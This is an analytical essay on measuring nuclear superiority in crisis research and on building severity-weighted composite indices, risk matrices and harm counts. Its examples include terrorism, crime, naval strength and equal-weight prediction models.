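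Researchers can use a yes-or-no measure of nuclear possession to test whether states behave differently once they have the bomb, but not whether the size or quality of an arsenal matters. Possession cannot explain which side prevails in a crisis between two nuclear powers, because both score one.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, makes this objection to the 2009 studies and uses a new dataset on the stability of the balance between nuclear-armed states. A balance is usually called stable when neither side could gain by striking first. Trager found a powerful relationship between stability and the likelihood of conflict. If that finding holds up, the possession indicator omits a difference among nuclear states that affects how often they fight.

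A yes-or-no measure of possession also hides differences among states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear latency is a graded measure of how close these states are to building a weapon, usually based on their ability to make fissile material. In 2015 Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. Such data can distinguish Iran from a country with no nuclear industry, although both score zero on possession.

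But latency is a graded measure only if researchers record several levels of it. Recording only whether a state has an enrichment plant produces another yes-or-no variable, with an earlier threshold. Latency also can't distinguish between nuclear powers in a crisis, because they have all reached the top of the scale.

### Warheads and winning

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) uses arsenal size to explain the outcomes of crises between nuclear-armed states. It treats a crisis as a contest in which each side accepts some risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk tends to win. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less if war comes, so it can run a greater risk, even when both sides could retaliate after being attacked.

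This theory is about severity, since it depends on how much damage each side expects. Kroenig tested it by counting warheads. The side with more scored one for superiority and the other scored zero, whether the margin was a single warhead or many thousands. The outcomes came from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset, which records whether each participant achieved its goals. Kroenig counted only a clear victory as success, and treated compromise, stalemate and defeat as failure.

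The data covered 20 crises between 1946 and 2001. These produced 26 pairs of opponents, because some crises involved more than two nuclear powers. Each pair was counted once from each side, which made 52 observations. The superior side achieved its goals 53% of the time and the inferior side 15%. The advantage remained after Kroenig controlled for conventional military strength, the stakes and the ability to retaliate.

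*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, appeared in the same issue of *International Organization* and reached a different conclusion. It studied compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change the status quo and threatens force if it refuses. Sechser's dataset contains 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001. Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than non-nuclear states, and having the larger arsenal did not reliably help. Only a show of force during the crisis consistently predicted success.

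Kroenig (2013) responded that the dataset must be flawed. In 10 of 29 statistical models in the study's appendix, threats by nuclear states were significantly less likely to succeed, and some models suggested that conventional weakness made threats more likely to succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, answered that weak states often have good reasons to resist a powerful challenger, such as protecting their reputation. They also argued that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are comfortable. They are right, though a result this odd is a fair reason to recheck how the data were collected.

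The two studies could both be correct. One was about which nuclear power gets what it wants in a crisis, and the other was about whether threats make an opponent give something up. An arsenal might help a state hold its position without helping it extract concessions. In practice the distinction is hard to draw. Kroenig's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, where the American demand was compellence if the status quo included Soviet missiles in Cuba, and deterrence if the status quo was the situation just before they arrived.

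### Whose warheads count

One of Sechser and Fuhrmann's objections to Kroenig's data concerned which warheads to count for each side. In the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States and its allies, although the United States had far more warheads. That outcome seems to be evidence against an advantage from nuclear superiority. Kroenig's data nevertheless drew four observations from the crisis in which the superior side won or the inferior side lost, because he compared the Soviet Union separately with Britain and with France, whose arsenals were tiny or non-existent. When Sechser and Fuhrmann credited allies with each other's warheads, the effect of superiority disappeared.

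Kroenig thought it made no sense to credit a state with its ally's warheads, and pointed to the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France invaded Egypt without telling the United States, which then pressed them to withdraw while the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against London and Paris. Counting American warheads as Britain's would give Britain nuclear superiority in a crisis where the American government was working against it.

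American warheads protected Britain over Berlin but did little to protect it over Suez, so any fixed rule for counting an ally's warheads will misrepresent one of the two crises. Kroenig preferred to leave out states that had a nuclear-armed protector, and reported that the result still held.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected that listing each pair twice doubled the sample without adding information. Kroenig replied that this was standard practice and that it preserved cases in which both sides, or neither, got what they wanted. The pattern was also visible in the 20 crises themselves. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of them (55%), and at least one inferior state did in 4 (20%). The difference is noticeable, but a few disputed cases could change it a good deal.

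### A p-value that moved

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran Kroenig's analysis in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority* (May 2013). They first checked only the calculation of uncertainty, keeping all his historical judgements and warhead numbers unchanged.

The two observations from one pair are closely related, because an American victory over the Soviet Union usually means a Soviet failure. Kroenig's method allowed for this by grouping them, a procedure called clustering. But an error in the variable that identified the groups sorted the data into 17 clusters instead of 26. Sechser and Fuhrmann had also noticed this error. Correcting it increased the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, by about 43%.

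The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if superiority made no difference, and researchers commonly ask for less than 0.05. In the original analysis it was 0.003. With the clusters corrected it rose to 0.039. The usual formula still understates uncertainty when there are few clusters, and with a version better suited to small samples the p-value was 0.072. (The draft's text prints this last figure as 0.7198, but its chart has it right.)

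Kroenig had already dismissed the clustering error in the reply to Sechser and Fuhrmann that March, saying it did not affect the results. The p-value did stay below 0.05 when only that error was fixed, but the finding became much weaker. With the better formula, some of Kroenig's other checks also no longer supported the finding. For instance, leaving out Britain and France made the effect insignificant with either version of the correction.

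The strength of the evidence does not change sharply between 0.039 and 0.072. The more important problem is that 26 pairs provide little evidence. For some of the effects Higgins and colleagues estimated, the plausible range ran from almost nothing to an increase of more than 80% in the probability of victory.

### Disputed cases

Higgins and colleagues then proposed changes to the data.

| Case | Kroenig's treatment | Proposed change | Reason |
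| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin Wall, 1961 (France) | Included | Remove | France had no usable weapons until 1964 |
| Six Day War, 1967 (Israel) | Included | Remove | CIA reports suggest that Israel had none until later that year |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2001 | One side superior | Neither superior | Estimates of the two arsenals overlap |
| Congo, 1964 | US victory | Remove | The United States only helped a Belgian rescue mission |
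| Korean War, 1950 | Stalemate for the Soviet Union | Soviet victory | US forces failed to defeat North Korea |
| Ussuri River, 1969 | Soviet victory | Stalemate | Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | US victory | Stalemate | China may never have intended to invade |

Only the changes for France, Israel, India and Pakistan concern arsenals. Outside estimates for India and Pakistan were too vague to show which country had more warheads. Over the preceding decade, they ranged from effectively zero to 90 for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan. In a simple test of whether superior states win more often, the relationship was significant only if India was treated as the superior side. A yes-or-no measure of superiority makes this problem worse because an error of a few warheads can reverse the score.

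The other four changes concern what happened in the crisis. Kroenig's percentages imply about 14 successes in 26 for the superior side and 4 in 26 for the inferior side. Making three of the changes, which recode Korea, the Ussuri River and the Taiwan Strait, would turn these into 12 and 5. The gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to 27. Superior states would still have done better, but the evidence for their advantage would be weaker.

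Higgins and colleagues also asked how confident a reader would have to be in the changes before the finding failed even a lenient test, with a threshold of 0.10. It failed if each change had only about a 5% chance of being right, or about 20% without the change for India and Pakistan. These low percentages make the finding look fragile partly because it started at 0.072, already close to the threshold.

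Even if no case were disputed, the data could barely separate the effect of a bigger nuclear arsenal from that of a bigger army, because the side with more warheads nearly always had the stronger conventional forces as well. The only exceptions were two observations from the Angolan and Afghan wars, both involving the superpowers. Changing the measure of conventional forces, rather than of nuclear arsenals, did matter a great deal. When Higgins and colleagues recorded only which side had more conventional power, instead of its exact share, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.38.

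### The ability to retaliate

Results were more consistent for one nuclear variable, assured second-strike capability, which means that enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Higgins and colleagues found that states with this capability won more often, and the relationship was significant at the 5% level in all but two of their specifications.

This is also a yes-or-no variable, but it is more useful than whether a state has any weapons at all. One explanation is that the harm leaders care about grows little once a few cities are at risk. If ten nuclear explosions would be as politically unacceptable as a thousand, a state with 12,999 warheads has no more reason to back down than one with 13,000. The important factor would be whether the enemy could prevent retaliation altogether.

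The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from the same 26 pairs, and Higgins and colleagues urge caution about it. The variable also cannot explain who wins when both sides have a secure force, as the superpowers did for much of the Cold War.

### Measuring the balance differently

All these tests used the number of warheads. In the critique *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, US Air Force officer McGinnis-Welsh reports Kroenig's view that no better measure existed. Kroenig's later book, the subject of H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (2019), compared arsenals by expected damage, using launchable warheads, cities and deaths.

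Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, challenged the earlier research's assumptions that warhead numbers are a good measure of nuclear capability and that states know the nuclear balance. Logan used new data to repeat two prominent studies with other measures, and found that the results depended on the measure.

According to McGinnis-Welsh, Logan's new measures affected Kroenig's study and Sechser and Fuhrmann's study differently. In Kroenig's, nuclear superiority was no longer a significant factor in who won crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann's still showed little sign that the nuclear balance affected whether compellent threats succeeded. The two studies contradicted each other less under the new measures, so the contradiction came at least partly from counting warheads.

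The total number of warheads can mislead, as one of Logan's examples shows. In 1966 the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but barely half were thought to be loaded on missiles or bombers. The number of warheads was also a poor guide to the number of delivery vehicles. A leader who wanted to know what the enemy could launch that week would have needed a different figure from the total in the datasets.

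Levy's figures for long-range forces suggest how a new measure could alter the results. The Soviet Union drew level with the United States in equivalent megatonnage in 1972, but was still slightly behind in warheads in 1984. For the years in between, the two measures name opposite sides as superior. Kroenig's dataset has at least four superpower crises from that period: the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the Angolan war, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the Able Archer scare of 1983. Switching from warheads to equivalent megatonnage would reverse the superiority score in all four, without any change in the forces or in what happened. (Kroenig used whole stockpiles, which include shorter-range weapons, so the exact cases would differ.)

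Four reversals are a large share of only 20 crises. Higgins and colleagues had already found that removing the Afghan crisis alone made Kroenig's result insignificant, even with the more generous of their corrections. The effect of the choice of measure is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the small sample. In a sample of several hundred crises, a few reversed scores might make little difference.

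### What leaders believed

Logan's other objection applies to every measure, however well it reflects physical damage. A nuclear lead can influence a leader's decisions only if the leader believes it exists. Logan concluded from archives and interviews in both superpowers that governments understood the nuclear balance inconsistently and subjectively, and that the two sides did not necessarily see it alike. They looked at several characteristics of each other's forces, some of which were not quantified, and their information was often wrong.

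McGinnis-Welsh adds that American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles were often off by as much as 20%. India probably had more warheads than Pakistan during their confrontations, but Pakistani officials boasted that their weapons and command systems were better. The two governments probably did not know how many warheads the other had.

How governments perceive arsenals complicates the case for severity-weighted measures. If a government judges the balance by counting warheads, the count will predict its behavior better than equivalent megatonnage will, even if megatonnage tracks the damage more closely. During the missile gap scare, an accurate measure of both arsenals would have been a poor guide to American fears.

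### Small leads and large ones

Another response to the weakness of warhead counts is to use them only where the difference is too big to be in doubt. Sukin (2023), in *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior*, describes work with Abby Fanlo that takes this approach. Differences in yield, accuracy or readiness could easily make an arsenal of 900 warheads more capable than one of 1,000, but they are very unlikely to make the smaller arsenal more capable when the other side has a thousand times as many warheads.

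Sukin and Fanlo tested every possible ratio between the two arsenals as the cut-off for a meaningful lead, using ICB crises up to 2010. At each cut-off, they left out the crises in which the arsenals were more evenly matched. When a lead of one warhead was enough, superiority appeared to help, as in Kroenig's study. When the superior side had to have at least twice as many warheads, the advantage disappeared, and at larger ratios superiority was associated with failure. The weaker state deterred its opponent 82% of the time when one arsenal was at least 18 times larger. When it was at least 50 times larger, the stronger state always failed, with the arguable exception of the Soviet Union against France in the Berlin Wall crisis, when France had no usable weapons.

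All these tests use the same kind of warhead data, so the reversal comes from how the researchers turned the data into a measure of superiority and from which crises remain. Each higher ratio removes cases from an already small sample, and "always" at the highest ratios may describe very few crises. Sukin thinks weaker states prevail because they show more resolve, often because their survival is at stake. Weaker states may also be selective about which confrontations they enter, since a state facing an arsenal 50 times the size of its own has every reason to avoid one unless the issue matters enormously to it. If so, a large ratio would be associated with the stronger state's failure without causing it.

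Results from Sukin's method would still depend partly on the choice of measure today. The United States leads China about six to one in usable warheads but only 2.2 to one in yield, so with a cut-off of five to one, a crisis between them would count as lopsided by warheads but evenly matched by yield. A crisis between the United States and North Korea would count as lopsided by either measure, because the American lead is about 60 to one in warheads and more than 200 to one in yield.

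### Before and inside the crisis

A large arsenal might discourage opponents from starting a crisis at all. Studies of who wins crises would miss this effect because they include only the crises that happened. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested the idea with new data on strategic nuclear forces. States with superior arsenals were no less likely to face a crisis started by a nuclear-armed opponent, and the result held with various measures of the nuclear balance.

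Suh's finding held up when the measure of the arsenal changed, but Kroenig's did not. This may be partly because Suh studied whether crises start and Kroenig studied how they turn out. A null result like Suh's also holds up more easily, since nuclear crises may be too rare for any measure to reveal a real but modest effect. Still, Suh's result makes it less plausible that using warhead counts hid a strong deterrent effect.

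Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suspect that the problem is the search for one general effect. They argue that different crises follow different logics, so results change with the method, the selection of cases and the coding. An advantage that matters in one kind of crisis could be irrelevant in another, and an average over both would depend on how many of each the dataset contained.

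In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) used documents rather than statistics to examine four crises that supporters of superiority often cite: Cuba in 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Yom Kippur War and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. They conclude that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure. Preble and Ruiz set out to refute the case for superiority, so their reading is not neutral, but using their opponents' preferred examples is a harder test than choosing their own.

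They also object that supporters of superiority leave out the concessions the stronger side made. Kroenig codes the Cuban missile crisis as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, and the American arsenal was then about eight times larger. Preble and Ruiz say the crisis ended in compromise. Kroenig's rules count a compromise as a failure for both sides, so recoding the crisis that way would remove a success for the superior side, whether arsenals are measured in warheads or megatons.

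## How should an index weight unequal dangers?

Most research on nuclear crises has used a single measure of each arsenal, but analysts can combine several measures into a composite index. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre. It has ten steps, but the main work, whether the index covers universities or AI capabilities, is to choose indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them, combine them and test how much the ranking depends on those decisions.

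### Choosing, scaling and weighting

The choice of indicators depends on how the index defines the danger. The Global Terrorism Index, for example, leaves out violence by governments. In 2026 Afghanistan fell out of its ten most affected countries for the first time. Terrorism there had declined, but the index also no longer includes violence by the Taliban, because they are now the government (Institute for Economics & Peace, *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, 2026).

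Overlapping indicators can count the same thing more than once. Four of Santa Fe Corporation's six measures of Soviet and American weapons largely reflected the size of land-based missiles, so an equally weighted average of the six would have given missile size about two-thirds of the weight. But correlation alone doesn't prove that two indicators are duplicates. The OECD gives the example of the percentage of firms that use the internet and the percentage that have a website, which are closely correlated across countries (0.88) but may still measure different things.

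Indicators in different units need a common scale before anyone can add them up. A popular method is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

scaled score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Analysts can also scale the logarithm of each value, or use the ranks. The table applies all three methods to the usable warheads of the nine nuclear states in early 2026.

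| Scaling method | Russia (4,400) | United States (3,700) | China (620) | North Korea (60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min-max | 1 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Min-max of the logarithm | 1 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Rank, with first place as 1 and last as 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0 |

China's score ranges from 0.13 to 0.75 depending on the scale, although its number of warheads is the same in every row. The choice of scale therefore acts as a severity weight, even if it isn't labeled as one. On a logarithmic scale, going from 60 warheads to 600 counts as the same increase in danger as going from 600 to 6,000. That would make sense if the first few dozen warheads provided most of the deterrence, but not if the index was meant to show how many targets a country could attack.

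The usual next step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Q x_Q

Here each x is a scaled indicator, and the weights, w, add up to 1. The ratio of two weights determines how much of a change in one indicator offsets a change in the other. If one indicator has a weight of 0.4 and another 0.2, a loss of one point on the first cancels a gain of two points on the second.

Most composite indices use equal weights. This can be a deliberate choice, but the OECD warns that it can also hide a lack of evidence. Alternatively, each expert can divide 100 points among the indicators. The task becomes difficult with more than about ten or twelve indicators, and experts may give the most points to whatever they think needs urgent action, which is not always what does the most harm.

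### Rules of combination

Suppose an analyst scores two armed groups from 0 to 100 on three components of a danger. Group A scores 90, 90 and 10, and group B scores 60 on all three. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the analyst combines the scores.

| Rule | A (90, 90, 10) | B (60, 60, 60) | More dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean: (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 | 63 | 60 | A |
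| Geometric mean: (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3) | 43 | 60 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | B |
| Maximum | 90 | 60 | A |

The right rule depends on how the components produce harm. If they are nuclear material, a working design and a means of delivery, a group needs all of them. A's 10 is then a serious obstacle, and the geometric mean or the minimum is suitable. If the components are separate ways of killing many people, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, any one is enough, so the maximum is a better guide. The arithmetic mean suits harms that add up, where more of one makes up for less of another.

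Treating the scores as independent chances of success gives the same rankings. If a group must succeed at all three tasks, A's chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8%, and B's is 0.6³, or 22%. If one success is enough, A's chance is 99% and B's is 94%.

The rules also differ in how much each improvement raises the score. In an example from the OECD, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Adding a point to one of the first country's weak indicators raises its geometric mean by 19%, while adding a point to any of the second country's indicators raises its geometric mean by only 4%. If the scores measured the components of a danger that required all of them, acquiring the missing components would increase the danger most.

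A geometric mean does not work well with min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country on each indicator a zero. One zero makes that country's geometric mean zero, however high its other scores are.

The choice of rule also makes a large difference in practice. The Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations created to compare countries' technological capacity, has eight indicators. When the OECD recalculated it for 23 countries with equal weights, South Korea came 5th by the arithmetic mean and 16th by the geometric mean. South Korea had many patents, but very few internet connections and little income from licensing its technology abroad.

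A third method compares countries in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each one leads, ignoring the size of the lead. This prevents a large lead on one indicator from making up for several small deficits, but it doesn't always produce a winner. The CIA's nine measures for 1976 would give a draw, since the Soviet Union and the United States each led on four and neither led on the ninth.

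### Weights and real influence

A component with a large weight may have little effect on the final ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a component's real influence by how much the variation in final scores would shrink, on average, if that component were held fixed.

One paper gives the example of a dean who rates academics on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one-third for each. If the three scores are unrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the final ratings, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the last two, but its formula gives 11%.) Teaching has less effect on the ratings than publications do because academics differ less in their teaching scores.

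The dean could rescale the scores to give them equal variance, but correlation would still make their influence unequal. Even with weights of one-third each, if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, fixing either would reduce the variation in the overall score by 66%, while fixing publications would reduce it by only 23%.

Paruolo and colleagues found a more extreme case in the Sustainable Society Index, which gave the same weight, two-sevenths, to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world". Holding the first constant would have reduced the variation in countries' scores by 67%, compared with 9% for the second. They also found that, for four of the five indices they tested, no set of positive weights could give the components their intended influence.

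A component's influence in this sense depends on how much countries differ on it, so it is not the same as importance. If every nuclear state had equally accurate missiles, accuracy would not affect their ranking, but it would still affect how much damage a war could do. An analyst who wants to know how dangerous the world is, rather than which country is most dangerous, should not drop a component just because it doesn't distinguish between countries.

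### Multiplying severity grades

Many organisations use a simpler method, the risk matrix, which is a grid with grades of frequency along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority such as high, medium or low. Some organisations also number the grades and multiply them, so a hazard with severity 4 and frequency 3 scores 12. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that a search of one industry database for papers on risk matrices returned 527.

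The trouble is that the grades are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose each grade represents a tenfold step:

- Severity runs from 1 death (grade 1) to 10,000 deaths (grade 5).
- Frequency runs from once in 10,000 years (grade 1) to once a year (grade 5).

Multiplying severity and frequency grades can rank a hazard above one that is expected to kill ten times as many people. A hazard with severity 5 and frequency 1 scores 5 and kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years, an average of one a year. A hazard with severity 3 and frequency 2 scores 6 but kills 100 people once in 1,000 years, an average of one every ten years.

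Renumbering the grades as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would preserve their order, but the scores would become 16 and 8, reversing the ranking. Ordinal grades give no reason to prefer either set of numbers, so their product can't show which hazard is worse. If each grade represented a tenfold increase over the one below, adding the grades would give the correct order, because it amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. If the steps are uneven, the analyst has to go back to estimates of deaths and frequencies.

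Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that risk matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when no scores are multiplied. They can also give very different risks the same grade, and they correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Following the matrix can then be worse than choosing at random. Many of the dangers for which severity weighting matters most have this pattern.

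A well-designed matrix can avoid some mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which a matrix agrees with the underlying numbers. One is that a high-priority cell must never share an edge with a low-priority cell, because two almost identical hazards could fall on either side of it. Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and present results clearly. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the grades as measurements.

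### Testing the ranking

Sensitivity analysis shows how much an index depends on its designers' choices. The OECD's version changes many of the choices together:

1. List the choices that a reasonable analyst could make differently. For the Technology Achievement Index, these were the scaling method, whether to leave out one indicator, the rule of combination, the weighting method and which of 20 experts to ask for weights.
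2. Give each option a probability.
3. Pick one option for each choice at random, then calculate every country's score and rank.
4. Repeat this many times.
5. Report each country's median rank and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
6. Work out how much of the variation each choice caused.

The 23 countries shifted by an average of almost three places from the original ranking. On its own, the rule for combining indicators explained about 25% of the variation in this average shift, leaving out an indicator explained 15%, and scaling explained almost none. Interactions between the choices explained about half. The Netherlands did best when the geometric mean was paired with one method of getting weights from experts, and worst when the election method was paired with another. The OECD concluded that the index was not robust if experts really disagreed this much about how to build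 it.

Groups A and B show how such an interaction arises. Let w be the weight on the third component, with the rest divided equally between the other two. A is more dangerous until w reaches 37.5% by the arithmetic mean, but only until about 18% by the geometric mean. If one of these two means is the right rule, an analyst can be confident that A is more dangerous when w is below about 18%, and that B is when w is above 37.5%. Between those values, the answer depends on the rule. An analyst who changed only the weights or only the rule would miss part of this.

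A wide range of ranks can come from testing an unsuitable aggregation rule rather than from uncertainty about the danger. If a weapon needs every component, the arithmetic mean is the wrong rule, and including it in the test adds needless variation. When the OECD settled on a weighted sum first and varied only the other choices, the ranks were much more stable.

### National power and nuclear security

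The Composite Index of National Capability, from an academic project called the Correlates of War, is a common measure of countries' power in research on war. It averages a country's share of the world total on six indicators:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military personnel + military spending) / 6

The six shares need no further scaling, and all countries' scores add up to 1. But each indicator is a plain total, so a badly equipped soldier counts as much as a well-equipped one. None of the six measures nuclear weapons, so a new arsenal affects the score only through the money, people and energy it uses. In 2007 China scored about 0.20 and the United States about 0.14, although the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and China had a couple of hundred. The index is more useful for estimating how long a country could sustain a conventional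 war than how much damage it could do in a few hours.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, publishes an index of how well countries protect the materials needed for nuclear weapons. For countries that have at least a kilogram of such material, it combines five categories, each with a score from 0 to 100:

score = w₁ × quantities and sites + w₂ × security and control measures + w₃ × global norms + w₄ × domestic commitments and capacity + w₅ × risk environment

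A higher score means better protection. Because the score is a weighted sum, good treaties and laws can offset poor site security. With equal weights, a country with 20 for security and control measures and 90 in the other four categories would average 76 and rank above a country with 70 in every category. A thief needs only one poorly guarded site, so the lowest score may be a better guide to the chance of a theft than the average.

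### Crime and terrorism

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud introduced in 2016, applies severity weights to police records:

total harm = sum over crime types of (number of crimes × days in prison)

Each crime's score in days is the starting point in English sentencing guidelines for an offender with no previous convictions. A murder scores 5,475 days (15 years) and a rape 1,825. Suppose a shop theft scores two days, and a town has 5,000 thefts and two murders one year, then 4,000 thefts and three murders the next. The number of crimes falls by 20%, but total harm rises by 17%, from 20,950 days to 24,425.

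Sentencing guidelines are public and cover many offences, so the police can't choose weights that make their own results look better. But the guidelines reflect blame as well as harm. A murderer gets a far longer sentence than a careless driver, even if each killed one person.

The Global Terrorism Index weights casualties instead. Vision of Humanity's *GTI Methodology* gives the formula for one country in one year:

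raw score = attacks + 3 × deaths + 0.5 × injuries + 0.5 × hostages

A panel of experts helped set the weights. The index then averages five years, with the most weight on the latest, and converts the result to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 10.

In 2024 Pakistan had almost ten times as many attacks as Burkina Faso, but the index ranked Burkina Faso first and Pakistan second.

| 2024 | Burkina Faso | Pakistan |
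| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 111 | 1,098 |
| Deaths | 1,532 | 1,078 |
| Attacks + 3 × deaths | 4,707 | 4,332 |

Which country ranks first depends on the weight given to a death. On attacks and deaths alone, Burkina Faso leads only if a death counts for more than about 2.2 attacks, so a weight of 2 instead of 3 would put Pakistan first. Adding injuries and hostages could also put Pakistan ahead for that single year. Burkina Faso held its position in the index partly because the index uses a five-year average, and the country had lost even more people in 2023.

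Pakistan moved into first place in 2025. Its attacks fell by 5%, from 1,098 to 1,045, but its deaths rose by 6%, to 1,139. With one point for each attack and three for each death, its total rose by 3%, so the weighted total shows a small deterioration where the count of attacks shows a small improvement. A single train hijacking, in which militants took 442 hostages, added 221 points, as much as 74 deaths.

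The weights have very different effects in the two countries. In 2025, deaths made up 61% of Pakistan's raw score, so its index also depends heavily on attacks and injuries. In Burkina Faso, where the average attack killed 14 people, deaths made up 96% of the raw score, leaving out hostages, so the index is close to a count of deaths.

The index measures realised harm, so its scores can fall even while armed groups become more capable of doing harm. Deaths in Burkina Faso fell by 45% in 2025, mainly because far fewer civilians died. But the Institute for Economics & Peace warns that jihadists in the region have been attacking civilians less as they try to win support in territory they have recently taken.

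### Ships and missiles

The US Navy measures its size by counting ships, from supply vessels to aircraft carriers. Patton, in *Battle Force Missiles*, compares this with a count of the larger missiles that each ship can carry, leaving out short-range ones that protect only the ship itself and adding submarines' heavy torpedoes:

- hull count = number of ships
- missile count = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N, where mᵢ is the number of missiles that ship i can carry

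In data for 2018–19, the American fleet had half as many ships as China's and 10% fewer than Russia's, but it could carry more than twice as many missiles as China's. An average American ship could therefore carry more than four times as many missiles as an average Chinese one. China and Russia had many small patrol boats, while the United States preferred large ships built to fight far from home.

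The missile count still gives a short-range missile the same value as a long-range one. Many of the missiles in the American total were for air defence, and Patton cites earlier research showing that American surface ships were badly outmatched in anti-ship missiles. Counting fixed-wing aircraft that operate from ships would increase the American lead, because the United States had almost twenty times as many. Land-based missiles, which Patton leaves out, would help China in a war near its coast.

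Counting missiles also hides an advantage of having more ships. An American destroyer with 96 launch tubes can carry as many missiles as twelve patrol boats with eight each. But the boats can be in twelve places at once, and an enemy would need at least twelve hits to stop them all. The number of hulls is therefore a better measure than the number of missiles of how much sea a fleet can watch and how many losses it can take, though the missile count better measures how much the fleet can fire before returning to port.

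## When is a plain count better than a severity-weighted estimate?

A plain count is more accurate than a severity-weighted total when the weights are estimated badly enough. Comparing two arsenals by count in effect treats their mean weights as equal. A weighted total uses an estimate of the ratio between those means, and it is less accurate than the count if that estimate is off by a larger factor than the true ratio.

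By the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's figures, the average North Korean warhead has 1.8 times the yield of the average Israeli one. If that ratio is correct, comparing the two arsenals by count is off by a factor of 1.8, because a count treats all warheads as equal. That is a smaller error than an analyst would make by weighting the warheads with an estimated ratio that is off by a factor of two. But the mean yield of American weapons rose 19-fold between 1953 and 1955, and an estimate of that rise would have to be off by more than a factor of 19 to be less accurate than a count.

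Mistakes in individual weights partly cancel out if there are many items of similar size and the mistakes are unrelated, but not if the mistakes are all in the same direction, as when American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of whole classes of Soviet missiles.

### Equal weights and fitted weights

Research on prediction gives counting some support. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compares ways of combining several indicators into one prediction. Regression fits the weights to past cases. A simpler method puts the indicators on a standard scale and adds them up with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

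| Outcome | Cases and indicators | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 indicators | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 indicators | 0.33–0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 indicators | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat fitted weights in two of the three datasets. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them, and Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per indicator to overcome this. The study of patients had 78 cases per indicator, and the study of grades had nine.

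The human judges did worst in every row. Dawes also describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which features to look at but bad at combining them, which is a reason to be wary of experts' overall severity scores.

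Equal weights work well under certain conditions:

- Each indicator points in a known direction.
- The indicators are not negatively correlated with one another.
- They are all on a standard scale.
- There are too few past cases to fit reliable weights.

Moderate differences in weights then matter little. If X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) proves that equal weights lose little accuracy when the true weights on standardised indicators all lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so that the largest is at most three times the smallest.

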